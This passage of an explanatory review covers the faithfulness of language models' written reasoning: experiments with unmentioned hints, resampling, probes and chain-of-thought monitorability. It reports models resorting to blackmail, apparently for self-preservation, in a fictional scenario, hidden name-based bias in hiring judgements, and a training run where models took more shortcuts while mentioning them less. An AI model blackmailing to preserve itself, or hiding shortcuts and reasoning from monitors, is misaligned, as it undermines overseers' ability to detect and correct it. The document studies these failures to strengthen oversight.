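Methods that read, resample or replay a chain of reasoning all look for the decision in its text, and even a step that every annotator agrees on is only a place in that text. But a model also computes internally before and between the words it writes, and that computation may determine the answer before the model writes the steps that seem to lead to it. Faithfulness is the degree to which written reasoning reflects what produced the answer.

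### Unsound and unfaithful reasoning

An unsound argument doesn't support its conclusion. An unfaithful one doesn't show how the model reached it. The pen problem can illustrate all four combinations:

| | The steps produced the answer | Something else produced the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sound argument | The model takes £3 off the £12 and works out £11 from there. | The model remembers £11 from its training data, then writes the same correct steps. |
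| Unsound argument | The model takes 25% off one pen, which leads it to £8.75. | The user suggests £8.75, and the model writes a discount that fits. |

The two chains in each row could be worded identically, so a judge can assess a chain's soundness by reading it, but not its faithfulness. To assess faithfulness, researchers have to change something and see whether the answer changes, or examine the model's internal activity.

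A false positive solution can belong in either column of the bottom row. The miracle steps that Mang and colleagues studied probably belong in the right column, because the model could often give the correct answer without writing any steps.

### Influences that the chain leaves out

Later tests followed the pattern of two studies from 2023. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Turpin and colleagues, showed that models can leave information that affected their answers out of their written reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues edited the written reasoning to see whether the answer depended on it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, published in 2025 by Chen, Benton and colleagues, found that models trained to reason at length also omit hints they have used.

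In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied how a hint affects a model's reasoning when the reasoning doesn't mention it. They gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model multiple-choice questions with hints toward a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They selected 40 questions on which the hint made the model at least 10 percentage points more likely to give the hinted answer. For each question, they picked one chain of thought that ended in that answer without mentioning the hint.

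They then removed the hint from the question, cut the chain off after each sentence in turn, and had the model continue from each point 100 times. The more of the original chain they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, although it could no longer see the hint. The increase was usually gradual, so the hint had evidently influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in chains written with a hint.

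When a hint works this way, there may be no decisive step. Suppose the share of hinted answers rises from 10% to 70% over 30 sentences, by two points at each. With 100 rollouts per cut, the standard error of each difference is up to seven points, so which sentence shows the largest change would be mostly chance. Every sentence might also be true, since the cause is the hint in the prompt and the chain only carries its effect to the answer.

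Macar and colleagues chose questions where the hint worked, so their experiment shows how such an influence can spread but not how common it is. They saw something similar when a model decided whether to interview a job applicant. They changed only the name on the résumé, to suggest a different gender or ethnicity. Sentences calling the applicant overqualified pushed the model strongly towards "no". The names affected which considerations the model raised, although models almost never mention such a bias. An evaluator could correctly identify these sentences as influential and still not learn why the model wrote them.

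### Whether a stated reason matters

A stated reason may also have had little to do with the model's decision. Deleting the reason is a weak test, because the model often generates it again later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until nothing similar appeared in the rest of the chain. They defined a sentence's resilience as the number of attempts this took. To measure the sentence's influence, they used the same divergence as in *Thought Anchors*, but counted only the rollouts in which the idea never reappeared.

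They applied this to a fictional scenario in which models sometimes resort to blackmail, apparently to preserve themselves. They took 20 chains from each of four models and ran 100 rollouts per sentence. Statements about self-preservation, such as the claim that the model's survival takes precedence over ethics, usually disappeared after one to four attempts. Their influence on the decision was only about 0.001 to 0.003. With two possible outcomes and natural logarithms, 0.003 is roughly the difference between a 50% and a 46% chance of blackmail. Sentences that set out a plan had more influence.

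The resampling suggests that the statement about survival was closer to a justification added along the way, though a judge reading one of these chains might well pick it as the point where the model went wrong. This isn't conclusive, because chains that never return to survival may also differ from the rest in other ways.

When researchers in the same study inserted handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail, the models' behaviour hardly changed. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail altogether. The text around the insertion carried on as before in 24.5% of cases with handwritten sentences and 11.4% with the model's own. In a replay, a correction written by a person or another model may therefore fail because the model ignores unfamiliar text, even if the replaced step was important.

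### Answers that form before the text reveals them

A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes, and a probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from them. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used probes to find when two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, had settled on an answer.

One study compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from an unfinished chain of thought. A probe read the model's activations, forced answering made the model choose immediately, and a judge model read the text so far and reported whether the model had committed to an answer. If the first two methods could predict the answer long before the judge could, the text lagged behind the model's internal state. The researchers call such reasoning performative.

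The gap between the probe and the judge depended on the questions. On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, probes and forced answering were accurate from the start, while the judge caught up later. On the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved together. The table shows the difference between the probe's and the judge's rates of improvement. A value near zero means that predictions from the text and from the model's internal state improved at about the same rate.

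| Model | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.435 | 0.227 |

On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe was more than 90% confident of DeepSeek-R1's final answer before the model had written anything. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times while the probe's confidence stayed the same. On a question about Python, by contrast, the probe first predicted the answer that was correct for an older version of the language. At step 38 the model identified the difference between versions, and the text and the probe's prediction changed together.

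Difficulty also depends on the model. Within the DeepSeek family, the answer to an MMLU question was predictable earlier in the largest model's reasoning than in that of the smaller models, probably because the smaller ones have to work out more of what the largest learned in training.

Written signs of reconsideration reflected some real uncertainty. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. These responses contained about 2 reconsiderations, realisations or reversals per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the others. But the timing of these signs differed between models. DeepSeek-R1 tended to write that it was reconsidering an MMLU answer after the probe had shifted, whereas GPT-OSS tended to write it before. A sentence that begins with "Wait" is therefore some evidence that the model was uncertain, but poor evidence of when its answer changed.

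Even when a probe can predict the answer early, the model can still use the rest of the chain to check it, as the Python example shows. However, much of the text made little difference on MMLU, where stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy. The questions were all multiple-choice, and a probe that predicts which option a model will choose doesn't reveal how the model chose it.

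Agents can also settle on an action early. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained probes to predict whether a model would call a tool, and some could do so before the model had written any reasoning. The researchers then altered the activations to push the model towards the opposite choice, which reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. The written reasoning often justified the new choice. If an agent gives a bad reason just before a bad tool call, correcting the reason may not prevent the call.

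### Errors that probes can find

The clearest evidence that an error can arise before the model writes the text comes from a small model trained on artificial problems. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a program to generate school-style problems and trained a GPT-2-sized model on correct solutions only. A program could check every step, so they needed no annotators. The model was 99% accurate on new problems of the same kind.

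In a typical problem, several quantities depend on one another and the question asks for one of them. If X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and the question asks for Y, the model doesn't need to calculate E. By the time the model had read the question, probes could identify with high accuracy which quantities it would need.

On unfamiliar types of question, the model sometimes calculated a quantity it didn't need. In 51% to 84% of these cases, depending on the problem set, the probe showed that the model had misclassified the quantity as necessary before it wrote the first step. The unneeded steps were not false, and the solutions reached correct answers.

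Wrong solutions usually failed when the model tried to calculate a quantity before it had the values it needed. In roughly half of these cases, the model's internal state had wrongly marked the quantity as both needed and ready to calculate. In a companion paper, Ye and colleagues examined the model's activations just after it had named such a quantity. About 60% of the time, the activations now indicated that the quantity wasn't ready, but the model went on with the calculation anyway. Accuracy improved when a program used this signal to send the model back to the end of the previous sentence. GPT-4 made similar mistakes, but the researchers couldn't probe it, so it's uncertain how far these results apply to large models.

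Zheng, Wu and colleagues, in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (October 2026), used probes on the judge instead of the model that made the error. They gave failed runs from Who&When to seven open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They used three kinds of prompt to ask each model for the decisive step, then trained a probe on its activations to pick the step. In all 14 combinations of model and type of run, the probe was more accurate than the model with its best prompt.

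| What chose the step | Automatically built teams | Hand-built team |
|---|---|---|
| The model, with its best prompt (average of seven) | 18.1% | 8.2% |
| A probe on the same model (average of seven) | 42.6% | 24.0% |
| The same model after "grafting" (average of seven) | 31.1% | 21.4% |
| The best large commercial model, when prompted | 52.4% | 39.3% |

Grafting strengthens the link between the parts of the model that pay most attention to the faulty step and the parts that produce its answer. This helped, which suggests that the models had some information about the right step but didn't use it.

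That description may be too generous. The probes learned from labelled runs and the prompted models didn't, so the probes could also have learned where annotators tend to place the label. The study includes no positional baseline. Always naming the second step scores 26%, which could account for a good part of the gain on the automatically built teams. The probes also show only what a judge's activations contain while it reads a finished log, not when the agent that failed made its decision.

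### Models do more without writing it down

Written reasoning is becoming a less complete record. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

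One of the institute's tests measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. Nearly all the school problems in the localisation benchmarks would presumably take such a student less than six minutes, so a model could in principle solve them before writing any steps.

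The trend seems to come partly from general progress. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models reason better without written steps when their base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text more accurately. Some changes in architecture have the same effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of the link with perplexity. Pachocki and colleagues caution that the ability to reason without written steps is an imperfect proxy for monitorability. A model that can solve a problem without written steps may still write out how it actually solved it.

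Training can also change what a model mentions. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any released model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

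If the 26% is an increase in the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the penalty didn't depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change. By the end of the first run, someone searching the text for the step where the model decided to take a shortcut would have found none in more than a third of cases.

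Training can also make reasoning easier to monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) took three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor and rewarded them for reasoning that is informative about their own outputs. Monitorability improved in all three. But informative reasoning needn't be faithful in the sense used here. A justification written after the model has settled on £8.75 predicts that answer perfectly, although it played no part in producing it.

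### When the model needs the text

A model can do only a limited amount of computation per token, so on a long enough problem it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The text then becomes part of the computation. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) makes this argument for reading models' reasoning, and the GPQA results in *Reasoning Theater* support it. Written reasoning can also be useful without being complete. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) notes that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs.

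The argument applies to fewer tasks as models learn to do more without writing it down, and it doesn't guarantee that the text contains everything that mattered. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes between asking which steps a model took and why it gave its answer. A model may need to write out a long calculation and still not mention the hint that led it to choose that calculation. A reader can then use the text to look for a slip in the calculation, but the text is unlikely to explain why the model chose it.

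The conclusions we can draw from locating a step therefore depend on how we located it. If a judge finds that step 3 of the pen chain misreads the discount, the written argument is unsound from that step on, regardless of how the model reached £8.75. Similarly, the actions in an agent's log happened whether or not its explanations are faithful. If the agent paid the wrong refund at step 40, the payment happened at that step even if the agent invented its explanation.

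A replay that beats its control shows that the text of step 3 affected the answer. Macar and colleagues point out that text can affect an answer without explaining what happened inside the model. If the model writes £8.75 regardless of the correction, its answer probably didn't depend on that step.

Neither result shows that the misreading began at step 3. The model may have misread the discount as soon as it processed the question, but not written the mistake down until step 3. Sampling many new chains from the question alone can help test this. If nearly all of them contain the same misreading, the cause is probably the wording of the question or the model's training. A developer who edits only step 3 will then see the same mistake in the next chain.
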